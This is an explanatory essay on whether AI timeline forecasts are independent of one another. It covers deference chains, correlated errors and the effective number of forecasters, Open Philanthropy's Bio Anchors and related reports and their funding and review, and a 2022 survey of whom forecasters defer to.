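# How independent are AI timeline estimates? Shared communities, shared funders and the views of outside forecasters

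## What makes two AI timeline estimates independent

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. Some forecasters publish a probability distribution over years, while others give only a median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Two levels of capability come up most often. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as skilled people, and transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Studies define both differently, so forecasters sometimes give different dates only because they are predicting different events.

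Many of the best-known timelines come from people who know one another. They belong to, or work close to, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources) and AI safety research. They argue on the same online forums, and a few funders pay for much of the work, chiefly the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). Other estimates come from groups with weaker ties to this network of people and organisations: AI researchers in general, economists, and superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions in forecasting tournaments, though some of them belong to the network too.

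When ten respected forecasters name dates within a few years of one another, how much evidence that provides depends on how they reached those dates. If they worked separately and from different data, their estimates amount to close to ten pieces of evidence. If nine of them read the tenth's report and adopted its date, the estimates may amount to close to one. Independence does not settle whether the forecasters are right, since ten people can all copy a correct date or all reach a wrong one separately.

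### How estimates become linked

Deference links estimates most directly. A person defers when they move towards someone else's estimate because of who that person is, without checking the reasons. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that people in the network were treating each other's timelines as separately formed views when all the knowledge behind them might come from the same ten or so people, a figure not based on a count. Clarke asked people to state whom they defer to and how. An independent impression, by contrast, is the estimate a person would give from their own reasoning before adjusting for what others think. In the discussion under the post, Clarke said it can include an argument learned from someone else, provided the person finds the argument convincing on its merits.

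That distinction is hard to maintain in practice. One commenter pointed out that a person who hears "AI is so many years away, for these technical reasons" may believe the reasons persuaded them when they only supplied an excuse for adopting the date. The person may also hear only some of the relevant arguments, since the speaker may not know the counterarguments or may not pass them on. Another commenter described people doing the reverse, moving away from a date because a distrusted outsider holds it, which makes one person's estimate depend on another's just as much.

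Forecasters who read the same material can produce linked estimates even when none of them defers to another. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, quote an older list of causes: experts mostly work from the same data, have similar training, read the same public reports and discuss their views openly. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular forecasts, provides a current example. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI good enough to replace all of a company's human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The two work together on one model, which relied on measurements by the research organisation METR of how long a coding task AI can complete, as the group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. Any errors in METR's measurements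 also affect other forecasts built on them.

In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett gives an example of dependent judgments among people who need never have met. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, using a rule that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. An onlooker who hears one of them judge a bird to be male should be 90% confident that it is, and should be no more confident after hearing all the others agree, because anyone who knew the rule could have predicted the rest from the first answer. Likewise, when any number of analysts extend the same trend line by the same method, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the first estimate.

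People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, and those who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so surveys of the field select for people who were already optimistic. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, compared groups in the MIRI dataset, an older collection of public predictions named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median person working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. The gap between AI researchers and everyone else was larger still, though the samples were small. AI Impacts took these gaps as a probable upper limit on the bias, because the specialists' expertise could also explain them.

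Publication also filters which predictions get recorded. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it and are recorded as having made a prediction. The others have no reason to bring it up. A reader who collects predictions from the ten books finds only early dates, although no author influenced another.

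Critics raise shared funding more readily than any other link, and it is the hardest to assess. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treats paid interests as a reason to trust a witness less, and adds that an interest can distort even a sincerely held opinion. A grantee might drift towards a funder's known view in this way. But a funder can also link estimates without biasing anyone's judgement. It chooses which forecasters can afford to work on the question full time, and it may pay for a report, its reviewers and the survey that later seems to confirm it. Funding then acts mostly through the other links, by determining who is in the sample and what everyone reads.

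### Common evidence and common error

Good forecasters will tend to agree because they are all tracking the same fact, so agreement is not suspicious in itself. Barnett gives the example of two logic students who each answer correctly five times in six. They must agree at least two thirds of the time, even if they can't confer. Their agreement counts fully as evidence if, once the truth is taken as fixed, one student's mistake makes the other's no more likely.

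Independence depends on how correlated the forecasters' errors are. Averaging works when some dates are too early and others too late, because the errors partly cancel, but it can't correct errors that are all in the same direction. Forecasters who rely on METR's measurements will agree whether or not those measurements are a sound guide. If the measurements are sound, the forecasters will be right and averaging their dates does no harm. If not, they will all be wrong, and adding a hundred more who use the same measurements would not help. Their agreement can't show which is the case before the outcome is known. Even a sound dataset is only one piece of evidence, however many forecasters use it.

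This is also why published correlations between experts need careful interpretation. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and a mean of 0.60 among thirteen *Time* magazine managers and sales staff who forecast the magazine's advertising pages. The *Time* figure compares the judges' estimates with each other, so it would be high whether all thirteen were excellent or all made the same mistake.

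### How many forecasters a correlated group is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much correlated errors cost. Take n forecasters whose errors average zero, all with the same variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of their average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each covariance equal to r × s², divided by n²:

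variance of the average = (s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent forecasters, r is zero and the variance is s²/n. Asking how many independent forecasters would do as well as the correlated ones gives the effective number of estimates:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 forecasters with r = 0.5, the effective number is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so with r = 0.5 even a very large crowd is worth no more than two independent forecasters.

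| Correlation of errors (r) | 5 forecasters are worth | 20 forecasters are worth | Ceiling for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If each forecaster is typically off by 10 years, the average of 20 independent forecasts is typically off by 2.2 years. If the forecasters' errors are correlated at r = 0.5, the average is typically off by 7.2 years, and adding more forecasters cannot bring that below about 7.1.

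Suppose each forecaster's error has two parts, one that everybody shares (from a misleading dataset, say) and one that is personal. Then r is the share of the error variance that comes from the shared part.

Adding forecasters from a new group provides much more independent information than adding members to an existing one. Two groups of 10, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between them, are equivalent to 3.6 independent forecasters (1.8 per group), while a single group of 20 with the same internal correlation is equivalent to 1.9. Adding one outsider whose estimate is uncorrelated with that single group's would raise the effective number from 1.9 to 2.9, but only if the reader gives the outsider about a third of the total weight. In a plain average of all 21, the effective number is only 2.1 because the outsider has so little weight.

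Deferring to others can be sensible for each forecaster and still make the published estimates harder to combine. Suppose 20 independent forecasters, each typically 10 years out, meet and all adopt the group's average. Each is now typically only 2.2 years out, but their estimates are perfectly correlated, so the effective number of estimates has dropped from 20 to 1, although nobody has lost any information. A reader who assumes the 20 improved estimates are independent will wrongly conclude that their average is good to within half a year. A partial remedy is for forecasters to publish two figures, one from before they defer and one from after. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* does something close to this. It lists the outputs of the group's models separately from its "all-things-considered" forecasts, which include further adjustments.

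The formula makes assumptions that AI timelines may not meet. It treats forecasters as equally accurate and every pair as equally correlated, but *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) proves that it still holds for a plain average of unequal forecasters if r is the average covariance divided by the average variance. The assumption that errors average zero is more serious. If selection has biased a whole group towards early dates, averaging does not reduce that bias, and the effective number does not reflect it.

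The larger difficulty is that nobody has measured r for AI timelines. Diebold and colleagues could measure it for economists because the US Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected quarterly forecasts since 1968, and the outcomes are known. They found r of 0.80 to 0.84 for forecasts of economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. The survey has about 40 participants, but their growth forecasts together contain barely more information than one independent economist's. These values may not apply to AI timelines, because they describe forecasts up to a year ahead by people with similar data and well-tested models. Timelines might have a lower r, since methods differ more, or a higher one, since forecasters have so little evidence to draw on. AGI will arrive at most once, so there is no long series of outcomes from which to calculate r.

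A reader also cannot infer r from how close the estimates are. Suppose the reader has only ten medians, with a standard deviation of three years. That spread is typical of ten independent forecasters who are each off by about 3 years, and their average would be off by about 1 year. It is equally typical of ten forecasters who are each off by about 9.5 years with r = 0.9, and their average would be off by about 9 years.

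### Whether someone who learned a view from others adds anything

The formula treats dependence as a number. Philosophers have argued about what dependence is, and whether a person who got a belief from someone else adds any weight to it. Goldman begins with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He argues that a thousand followers give an outsider no more reason to accept the guru's view than the guru alone does, and that a rumour becomes no more credible when another person merely repeats it.

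His argument is Bayesian. Let H be the claim that AGI will arrive before 2040, and suppose that forecaster X believes H. This raises the odds of H by the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

When Y turns out to believe H as well, the odds rise by a further factor:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

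For a blind follower, both of these probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman extends this to people who follow X only some of the time. Y might follow X 80% of the time, or 40%, and still add nothing, as long as the percentage is the same whether H is true or false. He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Barnett describes a similar case, in which someone rolls a die to decide whether to copy an answer or reverse it. Differences between timeline estimates are therefore not proof of independence. If someone takes a famous median and adds a few years on a whim, the new date adds no information.

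Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agreed that siding with the view more experts hold is often a bad idea, but denied that the principle behind Goldman's argument holds in general. In Coady's view, the formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption, and its failure also changes what one should think about rumours. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. As Barnett sets out her case, she distinguished followers who parrot a source from followers who rely on it autonomously, assessing its reliability, watching for counterevidence and comparing the claim with what else they know. A follower who double-checks an answer adds evidence, and so does one who only vets the source, because the decision to trust it is itself evidence that it is trustworthy. Lackey thought that the irrationality of parroting a source was enough to explain why the follower's opinion carries no weight, without a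 special rule about dependence.

The sides disagree less about double-checking than they seem to. Goldman had already accepted that Y's agreement adds weight if Y has listened to X's reasons, considered objections that X never thought of and found that they fail. We can calculate how much weight from figures in Barnett's examples. Suppose a first analyst answers a yes-or-no question and is right five times in six, which gives odds of 5 to 1. A second analyst reads the work and catches half of any mistakes. If the second agrees, the odds rise to 10 to 1. An independent second analyst of the same quality would have raised them to 25 to 1. Checking therefore adds a good deal of weight, but less than a fresh analysis would, and it adds none if the checker never changes an answer whatever the checking turns up.

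Barnett proposes that a follower's belief depends completely on a source's when someone who knew how both people work could have predicted the follower's belief from the source's with certainty. This handles Lackey's vetted source well, because it counts the follower's favourable judgement of the source as evidence and gives no extra weight to the later agreement. If five people each decide, after careful thought, that a certain researcher is the best guide to timelines, they have supplied five assessments of the researcher but no calculations of their own, so all five will repeat any mistake in the researcher's calculations.

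It is therefore useful to ask what anyone who follows another source on AI timelines would have done if that source had been wrong. In many cases the answer will be mixed. Clarke gives a sample answer from someone who spent half an hour putting their own numbers into a well-known forecasting framework and got a median of 2030, but didn't know whether they accepted the framework's assumptions. Using their own numbers gives this person some protection against errors in the framework's inputs, but almost none against errors in its structure.

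### Three tests

Since r is unknown, it is practical to look for signs that it is high or low in a particular case. Three tests are available, and each misses different things.

One way to check whether two estimates are independent is to trace who relied on whom, through citations, acknowledgements, lists of reviewers, grants and surveys that ask people directly. This shows how a mistake could have spread, but not whether one did. It also misses people who made the same mistake by using the same method without any contact.

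Another test of independence is whether outsiders agree. If people with different training, no stake in the field and other sources of money arrive at similar dates, selection and funding are poor explanations of the agreement. Experts and superforecasters did not agree in a 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the main comparisons between the two groups, has continued to survey both, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also covers the general public. Such disagreement shows that the groups do not share all their errors, but not whose errors are larger. Later agreement is harder to interpret, because outsiders who have spent years reading the insiders' reports are no longer fully independent of them.

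The most direct test of independence is to wait for outcomes and see whether the estimates were wrong in the same direction. No one can do this yet for AGI, but some shorter-term forecasts can already be checked, and they are related to AGI timelines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, than people who expected it later. If forecasters with similar timelines all overshot or all undershot, that would be evidence of a common error. But the connection is loose, and two forecasters can be equally right about next year's scores while still being decades apart on AGI. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, differ in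 large part over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level machines.

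## The Open Philanthropy reports: estimates written, reviewed and funded in one network

Open Philanthropy funded work on risks from advanced AI, and the value of that work depended partly on when such AI would arrive. Few people studied the question, so Open Philanthropy's own staff did. One of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the organisation was interested in AI that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

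Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, had already put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10% in 2016. He recalled in *AI Timelines* (2021) that he and some colleagues had taken their early ideas mostly or entirely from other people, and couldn't state them precisely enough for outsiders to attack. They wrote technical reports partly to give critics something definite to criticise.

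### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, predicts when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative system. She weighted several estimates of how much they would need, based on the human brain and biological evolution. She then projected how much computation developers could buy each year and how much more they could do with it as algorithms improved. Her best guesses were an 18% chance by 2036 and an 80% chance by 2100, with a median of about 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2090 plausible.

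The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the report's error to one input, the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component. She relied mostly on a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who compared image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match the 2012 model had halved about every 16 months. She knew of one other systematic study, by Katja Grace in 2013, but used another researcher's summary of it. She then assumed slower progress than either source implied, because she doubted that gains on narrow benchmarks would carry over to a transformative system.

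Bio Anchors projected that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI later measured the gain at about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, the report expected usable computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Anyone who adopted Cotra's median also inherited this underestimate.

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to transform the world, a less demanding threshold than automating science in general. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She credited several of the changes to conversations with other people in the network, including Carl Shulman,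 Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo.

Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson extended Bio Anchors to include AI that speeds up its own development, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. Scott Alexander writes in *Ajeya Cotra* that she moved her forecast to 2040 partly because Davidson's work convinced her. Since he built his model on hers and she drew on his work for her revision, Davidson's 2043 and Cotra's 2040 are not independent forecasts.

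### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson had earlier tried a very different method in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He asked what someone should believe about AI timelines if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and knew only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

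The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession. If N attempts have all failed, the rule gives the next attempt a 1 in N + 2 chance of success. Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as one failed attempt gives N = 64, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of no success in the 16 years to 2036 is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 81/82 = 65/82, or about 79%,

which leaves about 20% for AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the very first year of research.

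Davidson replaced that 50% with a first-year chance of 1/300, which he chose by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies that researchers have set out to build. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + n), and the probability of AGI by 2036 falls to 4%. It rises to 8% if an attempt means a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by researchers, and to 15% if it means a fixed percentage increase in the computation used for the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so the next few years would include many attempts. He gave each of these three versions 30% of the weight and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. His central estimates were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100.

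Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains that Davidson's method, unlike Cotra's, deliberately does not depend on how AI works. An error in her estimate of the brain's computation would not change his number. The two forecasts are not entirely separate, though, because both rise with the growth of computation. Davidson also set his weights by intuition.

### Nine sources behind one forecast

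In September 2021 Karnofsky combined these reports with other work and estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His summary table linked to nine pieces. Two of its rows gave probabilities for advanced AI, and the others dealt with the burden of proof, meaning how sceptical a reader should be before looking at AI in detail.

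Karnofsky interpreted a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues as implying a probability of about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. He noted that a minority of respondents, who were asked a slightly differently worded question, gave much later dates. For Bio Anchors, he gave probabilities of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Bio Anchors draws on a report by Joseph Carlsmith about how much computation the brain performs.

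Karnofsky addressed the burden of proof by citing an essay in which the philosopher William MacAskill doubted that the present is the most influential time in history, along with a reply to it. He then cited Davidson's priors, which gave 13% by 2060 in addition to the figures above. David Roodman's projection of world economic history implied explosive growth, defined as more than 30% a year, between 2043 and 2065. Davidson examined the same possibility in a second report and found no good economic reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. Luke Muehlhauser looked at old AI forecasts to see whether past hype should make readers discount new ones, and concluded that people commonly exaggerate how bad the hype was.

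| Source | Author | Written at Open Philanthropy | Outside review | Overlap with other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Grace and colleagues | No | – | Grace's 2013 study informed Bio Anchors |
| Bio Anchors | Cotra | Yes | Machine learning researchers | Uses the brain report |
| Brain computation | Carlsmith | Yes | Over 20 expert conversations, but no published reviews | Supplies Bio Anchors |
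| Most influential time (essay and reply) | MacAskill (essay) | No | – | The reply answers the essay |
| Semi-informative priors | Davidson | Yes | Academics in philosophy, economics and computer science | Uses growth in computation, as Bio Anchors does |
| World economic history | Roodman | Yes | None | Much of it reappears in the growth report |
| Explosive growth | Davidson | Yes | Economists | Uses Roodman's analysis |
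| Past AI forecasts | Muehlhauser | Yes | None | No shared data apparent |

The nine pieces form six groups if those that use or answer one another are counted together. Two of the six, Muehlhauser's history and the debate over MacAskill's essay, don't forecast when AI will arrive. The other four rest on separate sources: researchers' survey answers, an estimate of required computation, a prior based on other technologies, and long-run economic data. Open Philanthropy staff produced all but the survey, and one person decided how much weight to give each.

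The authors also read one another's work. In the priors report, Davidson thanks Karnofsky for comments, along with Grace, Cotra, Carlsmith, MacAskill, Roodman and Muehlhauser. Those six wrote, or were lead authors on, six of the other eight pieces, and Davidson wrote a seventh. Comments don't necessarily bring estimates closer together, and here they evidently didn't do so by much, since Davidson ended at 20% by 2100 and Cotra at 80%.

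The survey, Bio Anchors and Davidson's priors gave different numbers for 2100, and a plain average of them would have been about 57%. Karnofsky's forecast was two thirds. If he combined only those three and gave the survey and Bio Anchors equal weight, his figure implies a weight of about 15% for Davidson. He published no weights, so this is only a reconstruction. A low weight would be defensible, because Davidson meant his result as a starting point for people to update with evidence about AI itself. But it would mean that Karnofsky's forecast depended mostly on the survey and Bio Anchors.

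Karnofsky also reassured readers that his probabilities were close to those AI researchers gave in a survey. That survey was one of his inputs, so some agreement was built in, and treating the agreement as confirmation counts the survey twice.

### The reviewers and the red team

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022) is the most detailed check of Karnofsky's post. Simon and Vasco, who took part in a contest for criticising influential work in effective altruism, examined the three sources that put probabilities on the arrival of advanced AI. They agreed with Karnofsky's reading of each, then fitted curves to the figures for 2036 and 2100 to see what the sources implied separately and together.

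| Year | Karnofsky | Range of the fitted curves |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | More than 10% | 8% to 25% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 11% to 42% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | 18% to 80% |

His figure for 2060 is higher than every curve they fitted. They still called it reasonable and gave two fair reasons for accepting his arithmetic: the curves fit poorly in the middle of the period, and the survey and Bio Anchors themselves give about 50% or more by 2060.

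Their case for relying on those two sources is weaker. They weighted each forecast by the reciprocal of its variance, which gave Bio Anchors 65%, the survey 30% and Davidson 5%. This method gives the most weight to the forecast with the narrowest spread, so leaving out uncertainty can increase a forecast's weight. The method is optimal only if the spreads are accurate and the errors are independent. Marius Hobbhahn, whom Simon and Vasco list among the reviewers of Bio Anchors, later judged the model overconfident because it treated quantities such as algorithmic progress as single values instead of ranges.

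The red team asked Karnofsky to define transformative AI more precisely, to explain how much weight he had given each source, and to check whether language barriers had led him to overlook Chinese research. They also noted that six of the nine pieces came from Open Philanthropy, which they thought might be because its research was valuable or because he knew it better, and they suggested adding other sources. They tested whether his conclusion followed from his evidence, but the exercise did not cover whether the sources shared errors.

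Simon and Vasco examined the reviewers' credentials but not the content of their reviews. Their list shows that the kind of outside review varied by report. Bio Anchors had six named reviewers, all from outside Open Philanthropy, but at least half belonged to the wider network. Jennifer Lin worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk. Hobbhahn had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism. Rohin Shah worked on AGI safety at DeepMind, and Sam Bowman was visiting the AI company Anthropic. Only Roger Grosse and Julian Michael are listed with purely university positions.

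Davidson looked further outside the network for reviewers, who included the philosopher Alan Hájek and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. The economist Robin Hanson also read the full report. The growth report went to university economists such as Ben Jones and Dietrich Vollrath. Karnofsky acknowledged that some reviewers disagreed on significant points, though he saw no case where a report contradicted a clear expert consensus.

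Outside review did not correct the largest mistake in Bio Anchors, its low estimate of algorithmic progress. The estimate was in the model when Karnofsky used its results in 2021, although Cotra had labelled it her weakest input. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out how little evidence supported it. Hobbhahn argued that progress would be faster than Cotra assumed, but only later, with two more years of data.

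### Grants, prizes and the choice of forecasters

Open Philanthropy supported Karnofsky's forecast mainly through staff time. Its employees wrote six of the nine pieces, and it commissioned the outside reviews. It also funded forecasters elsewhere, most clearly at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported two grants to FRI, recommended in December 2022 and totalling $6.3 million over three years.

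FRI's 2022 and 2023 projects were funded differently, which matters when comparing their results. Open Philanthropy gave no funding specifically for FRI's tournament of experts and superforecasters, which ran from June to October 2022. In the spring of 2023, it paid for an FRI project that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Open Philanthropy staff and others in effective altruism referred the worried participants to FRI.

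In 2023 Open Philanthropy's newsletter mentioned a prediction tournament on AI progress that the organisation had commissioned. So Open Philanthropy was both writing forecasts and paying other people to produce forecasts that readers might check them against.

Open Philanthropy also paid for work that disagreed with it. It described its AI Worldviews Contest as a search for new considerations that could change its views on timelines and risk (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The contest drew 135 entries, and six winners shared $225,000. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that prices in financial markets did not reflect an expectation of advanced AI within 30 years. Most of the other winning essays argued that AI was less dangerous than Open Philanthropy believed. The judges did not endorse every conclusion. Only the essay on markets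 was mainly about when advanced AI would arrive.

Schukraft announced a separate $75,000 prize for FRI's write-up of the 2022 tournament, calling its results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". This is evidence against the crude charge that Open Philanthropy paid only for agreement. It is weaker evidence about the earlier reports, because the prizes came two years after Karnofsky's summary. Someone with late timelines could win $50,000 for an essay, but to work on timelines full time they would need a funder that thought the subject urgent.

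The idea for the contest also came from within the network. In 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that challenged or informed its assumptions about AI. Nick Beckstead, who had earlier prompted and guided Davidson's priors report, later added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that FTX's bankruptcy made payment very unlikely and directing entrants to Open Philanthropy's contest. However, the Future Fund had planned to give superforecasters chosen by an outside company a say in the judging, which would have put part of the decision beyond the network's control.

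### Does shared funding bias the dates?

The fullest academic account of the network is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024). They asked how people concerned with AI safety build and maintain an "epistemic community", one with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied its online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and draws on it to warn about monoculture and to describe a community that depends heavily on trust and reputation.

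Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one, whose community-building and research reinforced each other. They treated forecasting as one way the community develops and spreads its ideas, so in their account timeline estimates also help to recruit people and persuade outsiders. They found that many Future Fund grants had strengthened the community and extended its influence, and that its members remained active after the fund collapsed. Open Philanthropy's reports fit this description well. Karnofsky wrote his summary as part of a series intended to win wider credibility for the idea that this could be the most important century.

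The study is good evidence that the estimates had ways to influence one another. It can't show how much they did, because an ethnography of one community has no comparison group and does not measure forecast errors. Any mature science also has shared methods, common funders and prizes. The authors had their own intellectual surroundings too, and their article appeared in a special issue on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

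If funding had biased the estimates, they should lean towards what the funder wanted or already believed. Karnofsky's belief was on record in a 2016 estimate for 2036, and Cotra and Davidson both gave figures for 2036 because he had used that year. After all the reports, his own figure for 2036 was still "more than 10%". He may have been right to begin with, or he may have started from that number and found the evidence compatible with it. That would not have been hard, since plausible inputs to Bio Anchors alone gave anything from 2% to 45%.

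The one large error that later data have exposed in these reports made Cotra's date too late, although the usual suspicion is that a funder worried about AI would favour early dates. Karnofsky's dates were also not early compared with those of people he did not employ. His median of 2060 was about the same as the survey's. It was five years later than the 2055 that users of the public forecasting site Metaculus then gave for AGI, although some of those users belonged to the network.

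Davidson's estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2100 is weaker evidence of Open Philanthropy's open-mindedness than it looks. His estimate was low partly because he left out nearly everything known about how AI was progressing, and nobody at Open Philanthropy had to accept it as a final view.

Some critics make the opposite accusation, that the funder favoured long timelines. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will probably be catastrophic, asked for evidence that anyone with a median timeline under 30 years had controlled substantial funding at Open Philanthropy before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. One reply to the post doubted that Cotra's estimate of 2050 had aged any worse than Yudkowsky's record, which includes an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030. The two accusations disagree about the direction of the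 bias, but if either is right, the funder's choices gave many people's estimates a common error.

Selection is harder to rule out than pressure on individual authors, because nobody knows what reports Open Philanthropy would have received from people who thought AGI was centuries away. Grantees also have reason to select. In *casebash's Shortform*, a forum user considers an organisation whose former staff have gone on to speed up AI development. Funders worried about existential risk might hesitate to support the organisation even if its research were excellent, so the user urges more care over hiring. An organisation that followed this advice would choose its staff partly by their outlook on AI.

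Despite these ties, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil still disagreed widely in a published discussion also called *AI Timelines*. Erdil expected many more unforeseen obstacles than Kokotajlo allowed for.

Cotra's own account points to social influence more than money. In her 2022 update she wrote that most of her social group had accepted short timelines at a gut level, which helped many of them justify their choice of career. Over the previous two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and very rarely that they were too early, although she thought almost everyone outside the group would have said the reverse. She was also less curious about outsiders' objections than she thought she should be. She saw an incentive against moving her dates much earlier, because a large revision would make her original judgement look worse. But because nearly all the criticism she heard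 was that her dates were too late, people were much more likely to point out an error in that direction than one that made them too early.

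## The 2022 survey of whom people defer to

While people around Cotra were telling her that her dates were too late, many others in the network were relying on them, according to a survey Sam Clarke ran in October 2022. Clarke was following up the suspicion that the network's timelines all came from about ten people.

### How one estimate gets counted three times

Suppose Eve wants to know whether AGI will arrive before 2040, and starts at even odds. Ann builds a model and concludes that it will. Her model is good enough that hearing her conclusion should double Eve's odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. Instead, Eve hears it from Ben, Carl and Dora, who all adopted Ann's answer after reading her summary but don't mention her. Eve assumes the three reached it independently, so she doubles her odds three times and ends at 8 to 1, or 89%.

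The inflated figure also makes Eve less likely to change her mind. Suppose she then finds evidence for later dates that is strong enough to divide the odds by four. Starting from 2 to 1, she would have dropped to 33% and changed her mind, but starting from 8 to 1, she drops only to 67%. If she tells Ann that she expects AGI before 2040, Ann may become more confident too, although the only analysis behind Eve's opinion is Ann's own.

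Ben, Carl and Dora could have prevented this by naming Ann as their source. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke expected several harms when people leave the source out. People would hold their timelines too firmly, and might conclude that the community had mostly settled the question because they kept hearing the same answer. Small groups whose members mostly talk to each other might converge on a date for no good reason, although Clarke accepted that it can be useful for different groups to plan for different dates. People who never explain how they defer also have little reason to check whether their method makes sense.

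One commenter described a real chain of deference from 2018. More than a dozen people had said that AI would soon reach a certain level of capability. When the commenter asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it, and the belief traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Almost nobody could or would explain the reasoning. Their opinions therefore amounted to roughly one independent estimate, which proved correct about a year later.

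### Whom the respondents named

Clarke advertised the survey on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people in the network discuss AI, and 91 users answered. They named whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. They could also name themselves if they relied on their own independent impression.

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported that respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone ranked lower. Clarke had expected more people to name the forecasting site Metaculus and the surveys of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues.

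Clarke also tried a weighted score, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The results hardly changed, so Cotra's ranking did not depend mainly on people naming her third.

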